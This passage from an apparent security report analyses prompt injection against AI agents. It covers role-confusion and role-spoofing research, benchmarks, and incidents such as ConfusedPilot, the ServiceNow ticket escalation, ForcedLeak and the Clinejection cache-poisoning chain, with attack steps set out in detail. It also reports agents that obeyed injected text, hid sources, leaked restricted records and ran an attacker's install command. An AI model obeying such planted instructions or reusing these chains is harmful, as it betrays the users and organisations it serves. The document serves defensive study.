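The researchers then tested the probes on text whose tag and style conflicted, by putting users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. An agent faces the same conflict when a web page contains text that reads like a user's request. If the models went by the tag, Userness should have fallen to about zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88% across four open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B). The probability of the tool role never rose above 20%. Other roles showed the same pattern. In one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% inside user tags.

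Ye and colleagues also tested whether these scores predicted what an agent would do. They asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to an outsider. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user. They made 1,000 attempts, measured the Userness of the command alone, and grouped the attempts by score. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Templates that claimed the text came from the user were 24% of the total but made up the entire top 5% by Userness. The paper also reports that text imitating a model's own reasoning could get past the safety training of several models, including GPT-5.

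The researchers call this role confusion and conclude that the model has no internal boundary between roles. The link with attack success is strong evidence that these scores matter, especially since Userness still predicted success among templates that all claimed to come from the user. But the conclusion that no boundary exists probably goes too far. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of two smaller models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to tell whether a passage was an instruction or data. In the strictest test, quotation marks that had gone with one role in the classifiers' training went with the other. The classifiers still scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model may therefore keep some record of what a passage is for, but one that has too little effect on what the model does.

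Role probes also seem to give a weaker signal in some other settings. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to newer Qwen and Gemma models and measured how strongly untrusted text in a user's message registered as system text. In this exploratory test, scores on the same scale ranged from 0.63 to 0.82.

### Results on newer models

Ye and colleagues probed fairly small models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Some larger commercial models do very well on standard tests of whether they follow the ranking of roles. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one. On average, models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user over a conflicting tool result in only 69.6%. In the tool-result tests,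 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 97.2%, while the open model Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%.

Models that handled one kind of conflict well didn't always handle the other well. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% when the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, but 61.2% when a tool result conflicted with the user's instructions. Results also depended on what the injected text asked for. Models resisted requests to disclose information in 80.3% of cases, requests to change the language or format of their answers in 49.8%, and requests to misreport what they had read in 45.4%. In the accounts office, an email might therefore fail to trigger a payment but still distort the summary that the clerk reads before approving one.

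A system prompt warning that tool results may contain injected instructions helped some models a lot. With a detailed warning, average compliance in the tool-result tests rose from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20's compliance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B's stayed at about 5%.

A model that scores high on a fixed set of tests may be recognising that the text came from a tool, or it may be recognising a familiar kind of attack. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly work by recognising familiar attacks, which would leave models open to new ones.

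In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough impersonation of the user, in which the injected text imitates both the wording of a user's message and the markers that separate messages. The genuine markers are special tokens that only the surrounding software can insert. If an outsider types the same characters, the model receives them as ordinary text. A model could therefore always work out the true role by finding the last genuine marker. The researchers argue that even a two-layer network could do this.

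The researchers used malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. Models refuse some of these tasks no matter who asks, so they first measured how often each model carried out a task when the real user requested it. They then put the same request in a tool result, disguised as a message from the user.

| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when injected | Ratio |
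|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

A ratio near 100% means the model obeyed the impostor about as often as it obeyed the user. GPT-5.4 had one of the highest ratios despite doing so well on IH-Benchmark. In simpler tests with everyday tasks, such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

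These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers let the attacker insert any text into a tool result unaltered. Real products can easily remove or alter characters that imitate message markers, but this doesn't stop text that merely sounds like the user.

Edelman and colleagues also found that models differ in what misleads them. When the models were asked whether a passage came from a tool, misleading wording hardly ever caused Gemini 3.6 Flash to answer wrongly, but false markers often did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the wording. The earlier paper's suggestion that style dominates therefore doesn't hold for every model.

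### Retraining and redesigning the model

Developers can train models on examples of impersonation, much as OpenAI did with its instruction hierarchy. Edelman and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-27B, which had been completely fooled by both misleading wording and false markers. Training on misleading wording protected the model well against new examples of the same kind, but it only slightly improved accuracy on a few types of false marker, to 36.2% at best, and didn't help with imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training on false markers gave no protection against misleading wording.

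The researchers built a very small model that suggests why. After ordinary training, it used a shortcut, inferring the role from the content of nearby text. After further training against misleading content, it relied on a different shortcut, the nearest role word, whether or not the marker beside that word was genuine.

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) instead changes the model so that it receives the source of each token as a separate input. The application gives each token a number, called a ring: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted outside content. The model uses the ring in two places.

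First, it adds a learned list of numbers for the ring to the usual list for the token:

x_i = E_tok[t_i] + α · E_org[r_i]

Here t_i is the token at position i, r_i is its ring, and α is a learned number that controls the strength of the ring signal.

The ring also affects attention, the process by which each token draws information from earlier ones. The model computes a score for each pair of tokens, and a higher score means that more information passes between them. The new design adds a term that depends only on the two rings:

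a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k + B(r_i, r_j)

The first part is the ordinary score, which reflects the content of the two tokens. B starts at zero for most pairs, but at a large negative number, −δ, when a token from the model or the user attends to an untrusted one. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so this multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^(−δ) before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If δ were 10, that factor would be about 1/22,000. An attacker can't change the factor by rewording the text, because it depends only on the ring.

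Zhang and colleagues added these components to four open models with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters and trained them further. On three sets of attacks unlike those in the training data, the attacks succeeded at most 0.05% of the time. They succeeded up to 17.8% of the time against the same models given the same final training without the new components. Attacks optimised with full access to Llama-3-8B's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 50% with no defence. When the researchers switched off the attention term, success rates on the three sets rose to between 12% and 98%, so most of the protection came from that term.

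However, these results depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. In their training examples for resisting attacks, they inserted a malicious instruction into a document and put only that instruction in ring 3 and the rest in ring 2, so the labels already separated the attack from the legitimate text. An office system can identify an email as coming from outside, but not which sentence is malicious, so it would have to put the whole email in ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress the legitimate content too. For example, the accounts agent might resist instructions in a supplier's invoice but also be unable to read the amount due.

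Their test of general usefulness doesn't show whether the modified models can still use information from an untrusted document. A judge model compared the modified models' answers to general requests with the originals' and preferred the modified ones 43% to 61% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. This shows that three of the four models kept roughly their general ability or improved. The researchers suggest adding rings, for instance to separate trusted documents from untrusted ones. Someone would then have to decide which outside authors to trust, and any mistaken label would be strictly enforced too.

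### Enforcing labels outside the model

The software that assembles the model's input has a record of each message's true role, even if the model confuses the roles. Edelman and colleagues use this record to detect impersonation. They train a probe on conversations of random tokens to read from the model's hidden states which role it assigns to each part of its input, then compare the result with the true role. If part of a tool result registers as the user's words, the system can flag it. In their tests, the probe separated clean and injected conversations almost perfectly and did better than classifiers trained on realistic injections. It can't catch an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone, and because it needs the model's hidden states, a company that rents a model over the internet would depend on the provider to run it.

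Asking the model who wrote each passage is much less safe. Edelman and colleagues found that this worked unless the injected text also told the model how to answer. When it did, Qwen3.5-27B identified only 25% of the injections, and Gemma 4 31B almost none.

Software can also enforce a label without relying on the model. In Ash's case, the file-deletion tool could have compared the requester's Discord ID with the owner's and blocked the request, however convincing the impostor was. The other three layers in Maiti's deployment don't rely on the model either. A sandbox contains the commands an agent runs, a separate program holds its passwords and keys, and network rules limit where it can send data. Even if the model mistakes a supplier for its user, it can't send files to a blocked address.

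These controls still need correct information about who is asking. In Claude for Chrome, the check was ordinary code outside the model, and it failed because no one had written code to reject scripted clicks. A check on the requester also can't stop a confused deputy. If the agent uses a new account because of the supplier's email, the payment request still comes from the clerk's verified session. To stop that payment, the system must either keep the email from the model, as GitHub's filter would, or check the bank details before sending the money.

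## Compromised and malicious insiders

A trusted author may want to do harm or may have lost control of an account, even if a system identifies every author correctly and enforces every label in software. GitHub Next acknowledges that, under its own filter, malicious comments from a hijacked maintainer's account keep the "approved" level.

Besides posting comments, the attacker could write instructions in an issue from a second, unconnected account and then use the hijacked account to add an approval label. If the project later blocked the hijacked account, the issue would stay approved until somebody noticed the label and removed it.

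### A colleague's false sales report

To attack an AI assistant, an insider may need only permission to save a file. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's documents. Copilot splits the documents into short passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, it adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. The attacker in the study is an employee who saves a document on the shared drive, where colleagues and Copilot can read it. She doesn't break into any software or change anyone's permissions.

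The researchers invented a clothing company with three employees. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report showing $50.5 million in quarterly revenue, with sales up in all three areas of her region, and the company plans to expand there. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about these sales before making decisions. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, wants the company to pull out of the region. She writes a similar report with revenue of $10.5 million, falling sales and a plan to close the region's sales operations.

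Eve's first attempt failed. When Bob asked about the sales, Copilot described and linked to both reports and named their authors. Bob could see that the reports contradicted each other, and a quick check would have exposed Eve.

Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report took precedence over all other documents. This time Copilot gave Bob only her plausible but false figures and never mentioned Alice's report, which contradicted them. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the document, and Eve didn't need access to Alice's file.

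In one variation, Eve also wrote in her report that it should not be cited, for privacy reasons, and Copilot gave Bob her figures without a source. In another, she wrote that the report was confidential, and Copilot refused to answer his question, even though Alice's report was still available.

An author label that separates employees from outsiders wouldn't help Bob, because both reports come from employees. Eve did write hers and had permission to save it there, but she had no authority to report the region's sales. A company could list Alice's figures as taking precedence over Eve's on this subject. That would be a more precise form of author-based trust, and it would settle this case. But someone would have to maintain such a list for every subject, and the list would make matters worse if an attacker took over Alice's account.

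### The deleted report

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker deletes the malicious documents. Copilot answers from an index that it updates periodically, so a change to a file takes time to affect its answers. With one malicious document among 100 genuine ones on the same topic, the false figures replaced the genuine ones in Copilot's answers after 74 seconds. With 50 malicious documents among 500 genuine ones, this took 406 seconds.

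The same delay occurs when somebody removes a file. After Eve deleted her report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds and gave Bob a link that no longer opened. When she kept the file but removed the false figures, Copilot continued to use them for about 74 seconds. In the published example answer, Copilot also attributes Eve's figures to Alice. That may be an error in the write-up, but if Copilot really did this, it credited the false figures to the person best placed to know the true ones.

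The window lasts only 42 seconds, so Bob would have to ask his question at just the right time. The window would matter more if an agent checked sales figures every few seconds, or if Eve knew when Bob's weekly summary ran. RoyChowdhury and colleagues conclude that Bob can't tell who misled him once the link stops working. That is probably true of Bob, but an administrator could often find out, because SharePoint, the Microsoft service that stored the files, normally keeps deleted documents in a recycle bin for 93 days.

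### Microsoft's later defences

In July 2025, Microsoft's Security Response Center described the company's newer protections in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. These include Spotlighting, which marks retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, and Prompt Shields, a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Microsoft also blocks some known methods of sending data out of its products. It is unclear whether the 2024 attack would still work against Copilot.

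Spotlighting and Prompt Shields both target the sentence that gave Eve's report precedence, and neither checks sales figures. If they worked perfectly, Bob would see both reports, as he did in Eve's first attempt. That would be an improvement, but it depends on someone having written a true report. If Eve writes about a customer that only she deals with, Copilot has no other account to compare with hers.

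RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that developers can't simply make the model ignore every instruction in a document, because the model is meant to follow some of them. The payment procedure in the accounts office is one example, but an employee with permission to edit it could remove the required phone call to the supplier.

### A ticket handled with an administrator's rights

Eve's attack changed what a colleague believed. In a test published in November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, showed that a junior employee could also use a senior colleague's agent to take actions. The test was on ServiceNow, a platform many organisations use to handle internal requests such as IT support tickets. A ServiceNow AI agent that can't finish a task alone can recruit other agents. By default, agents deployed to the same channel join the same team and can find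 each other.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, carried out the attack as follows:

1. He set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One sorted and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records.
2. He created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's.
3. As this user, he filed a ticket that presented an extra errand as a condition of finishing the job. The errand was to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary.
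4. An administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket. The agents carried out the errand, and the user could then read the restricted text in his own ticket.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent give a user the administrator role. He could also get records emailed outside the company where email was available. AppOmni gives no success rate, so the tests show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

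The attack worked because the agents had the rights of the administrator who started them, even while they followed text from someone with far fewer rights. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* describes a separate flaw that AppOmni found in the same product, which let people who hadn't logged in act as legitimate users. On October 30, 2025, ServiceNow fixed that flaw for most of the customers it hosts. The fix doesn't stop the ticket attack, because the ticket's author had logged in as himself. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents' behaviour in the ticket test was intended, and it clarified its documentation.

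Knowing who wrote the ticket could still have helped here if the system had used that information to limit the agent's privileges. Under the rule David C describes, they would have dropped to those of the ticket's author, who had no right to read the restricted ticket. The drawback is that people file many tickets because they can't do something themselves. An agent with only a junior employee's privileges couldn't, for instance, restore that employee's access to a locked account.

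AppOmni recommends that a person approve each action by tools that change records or send email. It also suggests dividing agents into small teams, so that an agent that summarises tickets can't recruit one that edits records. Both measures work the same way whoever wrote the ticket. The company also recommends continuous monitoring of agents, and it sells a product that does this.

### Changes to Grok's system prompt

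Costello's test user and Eve both had little authority, but someone who can edit the system prompt is at the top of the ranking. The model is supposed to follow that prompt. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, had two incidents of this kind with its chatbot Grok in 2025.

In February, users got Grok to show its instructions, which included one to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking because they thought it would help, and that the company had reversed the change.

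On May 14, Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, had bypassed the company's usual review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

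The explanations of how the changes happened come from xAI, which didn't publicly name the person responsible for the May change. If its account is right, the February employee was a well-meaning insider, while the motive in May is unknown. Grok couldn't distinguish either change from an approved one because both were made in the place reserved for the company's own instructions.

Training a model to respect the ranking of roles doesn't help when an insider controls a trusted role, and it can make the problem worse. A model that reliably puts the system prompt above the user will also follow a hostile system prompt, even when the user objects. OpenAI ranks its own rules above its customers' system messages, and Anthropic's constitution gives users some protections that operators can't remove. These safeguards limit what a rogue employee at a customer's company can do, but they offer less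 protection against one at the AI company itself.

Both changes also came to light because the public could see the results. In May, Grok's answers were so out of place that thousands of people could tell something was wrong. But if an administrator in the accounts office quietly raised the payment limit from $10,000 to $100,000, the agent would apply the new limit without behaving oddly, and the change might go unnoticed until someone checked the settings or a large payment went missing.

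### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after taking over several employees' computers. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the company's account, which calls the employees Engineers A, B and C.

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers achieved | How |
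|---|---|---|
| June | Learned the roles of engineers on the wallet team | A tampered software tool, which Engineer A downloaded through a search advertisement |
| September | Took over Engineer B's computer | A fake job interview with a malicious coding assignment |
| October 20 | Took over the computers of Engineers A and C | Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool |
| October 29 | Gained the means to run their own program on Binance's systems | Engineer C's computer and Engineer A's stolen credentials |
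| October 29, from 20:05 UTC | Moved cryptocurrency to their own addresses | A malicious script |

Binance noticed the June infection, replaced Engineer A's computer and changed the related credentials. But the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets, and in October they took over Engineer A's new computer. They found a token on it that let its holder deploy software, and used it to move 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

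Only one of these steps involved the AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed a model. The other steps did use well-known methods: a tampered download, a fake recruiter, stolen credentials and a token that granted too much access.

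Binance hasn't explained how the attackers used the tool. They may have planted instructions in something it read for the other engineers, which would have been a prompt injection from a real employee's account. The tool may instead have had permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, in which case anyone with Engineer B's access could have asked it to. It may also have been a convenient way to pass on an infected file. In the last two cases, the attackers wouldn't have had to fool a model.

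Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests the tool's permissions were too broad, although a company would probably do the same after any serious break-in. The theft is strong evidence that attackers can use a real employee's access to reach a company's internal AI, and that one hijacked account can lead to others. It provides only weak evidence about how models treat text from trusted authors. Without the AI tool, the attackers would have needed another route from Engineer B to Engineer A, but intruders often find other routes.

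### How often attackers hijack accounts

Most hijacked accounts don't lead to a record theft, and the best data on them comes from ordinary email. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations. They found 154 hijacked accounts used for lateral phishing, in which an attacker sends phishing emails from an employee's account so that they come from a real colleague or business contact. In a random sample of the organisations, about one in seven had at least one incident within seven months. About 11% of the attackers then took over another account in the same organisation.

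These figures are old, and more companies now require a second step at login. A second step doesn't help much against malware on an employee's own computer, as at Binance, because the employee has already logged in. The study also couldn't count attackers who took over an account and only read its messages. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 22% of breaches, excluding those caused by employees' errors or misuse.

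None of these figures gives the chance that an attacker will hijack a particular account, but a small chance adds up quickly in a large organisation. Let p be the probability that an attacker hijacks a given account during a year, and n the number of accounts. If the hijackings are independent, the probability of at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 0.1% and a company has 2,000 accounts. The chance that all of them stay safe for the year is 0.999^2000, or about 14%, so the company has about an 86% chance of at least one hijacked account. If its agent trusts text from every employee, an attacker will probably be among its trusted authors at some point.

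The probability of at least one hijacking in a year depends heavily on how many people the agent trusts. If it accepts instructions from only 50 accounts, the probability falls to about 5%. Hijackings aren't independent, since one often leads to another. For the same average number of hijacked accounts, this makes a year with none more likely, but years with any hijackings tend to have more of them.

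The risk also depends on how long attackers go unnoticed. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, found that intruders had spent a median of 11 days inside a network before anyone detected them. With these numbers, the company can expect two hijacked accounts a year. It would have at least one hijacked account about 6% of the time if each hijacking lasted 11 days, and about 28% of the time if each lasted 60 days.

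### Where the harm remains after filtering

A filter on outsiders can stop nearly all attacks and still leave most of the remaining danger in place. This table uses invented numbers to show how.

| | Outsiders, no filter | Outsiders, with filter | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reach the agent each year | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| Loss from each success | $20,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
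| Expected loss each year | $400,000 | $8,000 | $100,000 |

Most of the insiders here are attackers who have hijacked an employee's account. Their attacks succeed more often because the agent trusts the text, and cost more because the agent lets insiders ask for more. The filter is worth having because it blocks 980 of the 1,002 attacks and cuts the expected loss from $500,000 to $108,000, but insiders account for 93% of the remaining expected loss.

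The company should therefore focus next on insiders' attacks. Halving their success rate would save $50,000 a year, while improving the filter to stop 99% of outsiders' attacks instead of 98% would save another $4,000.

These conclusions depend on the invented figures, especially the loss from each successful insider attack. If that loss were only $20,000, the same as for an outsider attack, the expected loss from insiders would be $10,000. Insiders would still cause slightly more than half of the remaining harm, but improving the filter would help almost as much as dealing with them.

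The table also assumes that outsiders give up when the filter blocks them. Some may try to hijack an account instead. On these numbers, each additional insider attack adds $50,000 to the expected loss, so about eight more a year would cancel out the filter's benefit.

### Identifying and punishing insiders

Defenders of author-based trust can reply that insiders, unlike strangers, have something to lose. A company knows their names, keeps records of what they do, and can fire or sue them. An employee can't replace a career as easily as a stranger can replace a blocked GitHub account. On this view, a company can reasonably let employees' text through with few checks because the threat of punishment already deters some attacks.

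The argument can be put as a simple condition. Let g be what an insider would gain from an attack, q the chance that the company identifies the insider, and L what the insider would then lose. A person who weighs these up will be deterred if:

g < q × L

This probably keeps most employees honest. In the ServiceNow test, the malicious instructions stayed in a ticket under the user's own name, so a real employee who tried the same thing would have a high q. Eve's first attempt failed for a similar reason, because Copilot showed Bob who had written each report. Even if author labels don't stop an attack, they help establish afterward who was responsible.

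However, an agent can lower q. Eve's report included an instruction not to cite it, and Copilot left out her name. Bob would have no reason to suspect her unless he saw Alice's report. Eve could also delete the file and, if somebody found it, claim that the wrong figures were an honest mistake, though she would struggle to explain the sentence giving her report precedence. A system that always recorded which documents went into an answer, regardless of any instructions in them, would keep q higher.

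Not everyone weighs the consequences this way, either. The xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in February apparently thought the change would help, so the threat of punishment would have done little to deter them. The publicity over that incident also didn't prevent the one in May.

The condition fails almost completely for hijacked accounts. Binance's records would have pointed first to Engineers A, B and C, who were victims. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, though North Korea denies this. Binance can't dismiss anyone in that group. For such an attacker, L is close to zero, so even certain identification would deter very little.

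Detection also came too late to prevent the loss. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), an internal alert about large transfers prompted Binance to investigate and suspend withdrawals, but the attackers were still moving funds nearly four hours after the first theft. Responding quickly still helped Binance freeze about $2.85 billion of the assets. But the attackers had controlled Engineer B's computer since September, and everything they did from it was under a real employee's identity.

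Punishment may even slow detection. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job on a company laptop. He doesn't suggest that this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such a mistake. A company could make this promise and still punish deliberate abuse, but it would have to tell mistakes from abuse, and an employee who had planted a false document could claim that somebody had hijacked the account.

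## How outside text gains inside status: forms, tickets, code and other agents

An outsider's text can gain an employee's level of trust without the outsider hijacking an employee's account. It may only need to pass through something the organisation relies on, such as its customer database, its release process or one of its own agents. This is trust laundering, where text gets a more trusted label without a decision by anyone entitled to grant it.

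When an item draws on several sources, the cautious rule is to give it the lowest integrity level among them. If an item y draws on items x_1 to x_n, and L stands for integrity level, then:

L(y) = min(L(x_1), …, L(x_n))

If text ends up with a higher trust level than its source, either somebody endorsed it or it was laundered. Laundering doesn't require an attacker. A script that copies customers' emails into an internal wiki launders all of them, even though most are harmless.

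An organisation that never made exceptions to the rule would soon be unable to function. Invoices come from suppliers and bug reports come from users, so every ticket or spreadsheet based on them would stay at the lowest trust level permanently. Organisations therefore need endorsement. For example, an accounts clerk can call a supplier on the number already on file and record that the supplier confirmed the new bank account. The call doesn't change the account number, but it gives the agent a good reason to use it.

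Endorsement and laundering can both leave the same line in the records, one that marks the account as confirmed. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know who raised the level, whether that person had the right to, and exactly what they checked. An endorsement should cover only what was checked. If the supplier's email also asks the office to stop phoning him about changes, a call about the account number doesn't endorse that request.

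### A web form that becomes a customer record

In July 2025 Noma, the company behind GitLost, reported an attack called ForcedLeak on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Many companies use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which puts a form on their public website and saves each submission as a record of a potential customer, called a lead.

*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's report. The form's name fields allowed only 40 to 80 characters, too few for an attack, but the description field allowed 42,000. In that field, Noma asked how many leads the company had, what colour red and yellow make, and what the leads' email addresses were. Noma then told the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contained those email addresses.

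| Step | Author on record | Real author |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fills in the web form | "Alice Bob", the name on the form | The attacker |
| Salesforce saves the form as a lead | The company's own system | The attacker |
| An employee asks the agent to answer the lead's questions | The employee | The employee wrote the request, and the attacker wrote the questions |
| The agent writes a reply with an image link | The agent | The attacker designed the link, and the agent added the email addresses |

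The text gets a more trusted label at the second step. Salesforce has administrators choose a default creator for leads from the web, so the record can name an employee as its creator.

To display the image, the employee's browser would request it from the attacker's server, and the request would contain the email addresses. Salesforce limited this with a list of domains from which the browser could load images. However, as Martin (2025) explains in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, one domain on the list, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired and was for sale. It cost as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Because the list identified trusted parties by domain name, anyone who bought the domain would be treated as trusted.

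Noma's test made the attack somewhat easier because the employee's request told the agent to respond to the lead's questions, which comes close to giving a stranger permission to ask them. But nobody had decided that the stranger could have other people's email addresses, so the agent was also a confused deputy. Noma gives no success rate, and it is unclear how well the attack would work if the employee asked only for a summary.

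Salesforce took back the domain, and on September 8, 2025 it began blocking agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. This restriction prevents the leak but doesn't change the status of the form's text, which could still distort what the agent tells an employee. Attacks through public forms continued. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) reported that Capsule Security had used such attacks to extract company data through both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies released patches.

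A more direct remedy would be to label the description field itself as outside text and keep that label wherever the system copies the field. The same applies to support tickets that a program creates from customers' emails. An employee could still endorse a particular detail, such as a phone number, after checking it.

### A release under Cline's name

Software gains inside status in a similar way when a project publishes it, because users and their agents treat a release as the maintainers' work. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent.

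On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers had added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues on GitHub. As Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains, any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, found that the workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. He described how an outsider could get from there to the credentials for publishing Cline:

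1. The outsider opens an issue. Its title imitates an error message and tells Claude to install a helper tool. At this point the author on record is still the outsider.
2. Claude runs the installation command. The address in the command starts with the name of Cline's own repository, but it can point to code in the outsider's separate copy of the project. On record, Cline's workflow is running a tool from Cline, while the outsider wrote the code.
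3. This code fills the project's cache, a store of files that its workflows share, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes older files to make room, and the outsider's code puts altered files in their place. On record, these are Cline's build files.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files. The outsider's code now runs as part of Cline's release process and can steal the publishing tokens.
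5. The outsider uses a token to publish a new version. On record, the publisher is Cline.

No maintainer made a decision at any of these steps. The sorting workflow's own permissions only let it read the code and write to issues, but the outsider's text gained status through the shared cache, which the release workflow treated as a safe source. The stolen tokens could also have been used to publish the main version of Cline, because the nightly and main versions used the same publishing identities.

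Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the command every time. He reported the flaw on January 1, got no response from Cline and published it on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and replaced its tokens, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On February 17 someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except for a script that installed OpenClaw, the agent framework from the *Agents of Chaos* study, on the user's computer.

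*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the release was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. The publisher on record was clinebotorg, an account with a Cline engineering email address, but the real publisher is unknown. The release installed OpenClaw, which can run commands and read files. Users had not chosen to install it, though Cline calls the release harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project.

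It is also unconfirmed whether the thief got the token through the issue-sorting workflow. Cline explains only how an attacker could have done it, and Khan presumes that the publisher used this flaw. The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. Khan found signs of altered cache files in nightly releases that failed between January 31 and February 3. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test issues that the account "glthub-actions" (with an "l" in place of the first "i") had opened and closed by January 31.

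Cline told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which is an endorsement step. But npm accepted a package from anyone who held the token, so the attacker published without approval. An endorsement step like this works only if there is no other way to publish.

The security company StepSecurity, where Likhith works, flagged the release after 14 minutes without having to judge whether its contents were malicious. Earlier versions had come from GitHub's automated system, with signed attestations that linked each package to its source code and build process. Version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had no attestation. Checking for an attestation is stronger than checking the publisher's name, but an attacker who altered the package inside Cline's own release workflow might still have obtained a genuine one. An attestation proves which process built the package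 but doesn't prove that every file used in the process was clean.

### An employee who passes on an outsider's words

Laundering through an employee needs no flaw in any software. Suppose an intruder takes over the supplier's mailbox and emails the accounts office about a new account. The author on record is the supplier. The clerk pastes the paragraph about the new account into a ticket and adds "please update", which makes the clerk the author on record. A colleague reads the ticket and writes in the payments channel that the supplier has moved to a new account. The colleague is now the author on record, and the message contains none of the intruder's wording, so a search for copied text wouldn't find it.

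Neither employee lied or broke a rule. The clerk meant that the supplier had asked for a change, but her colleague thought she meant that somebody had checked it. The clerk had decided only to pass the request on. Her decision would count as endorsement only if it were about whether the account number was right and she had the authority to settle that.

Author filters generally miss this because they classify each item as a whole, by its author. Under GitHub's rules, a comment's base level depends on who posted it. If a collaborator quotes a stranger's issue in a comment to show a colleague, the quotation enters at the approved level, even though the gateway would have withheld the original issue. A maintainer who noticed could lower the comment's level, but that would also hide the collaborator's own words.

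Employees can reduce the problem by forwarding an email as an attachment, or by using a ticket form with a separate field for outsiders' text, so that software can keep the outside label on that part. This works for quotations but not for a colleague's paraphrase, so an agent needs a record of the phone call before it changes bank details, whoever asks for the change.

### Requests from other agents

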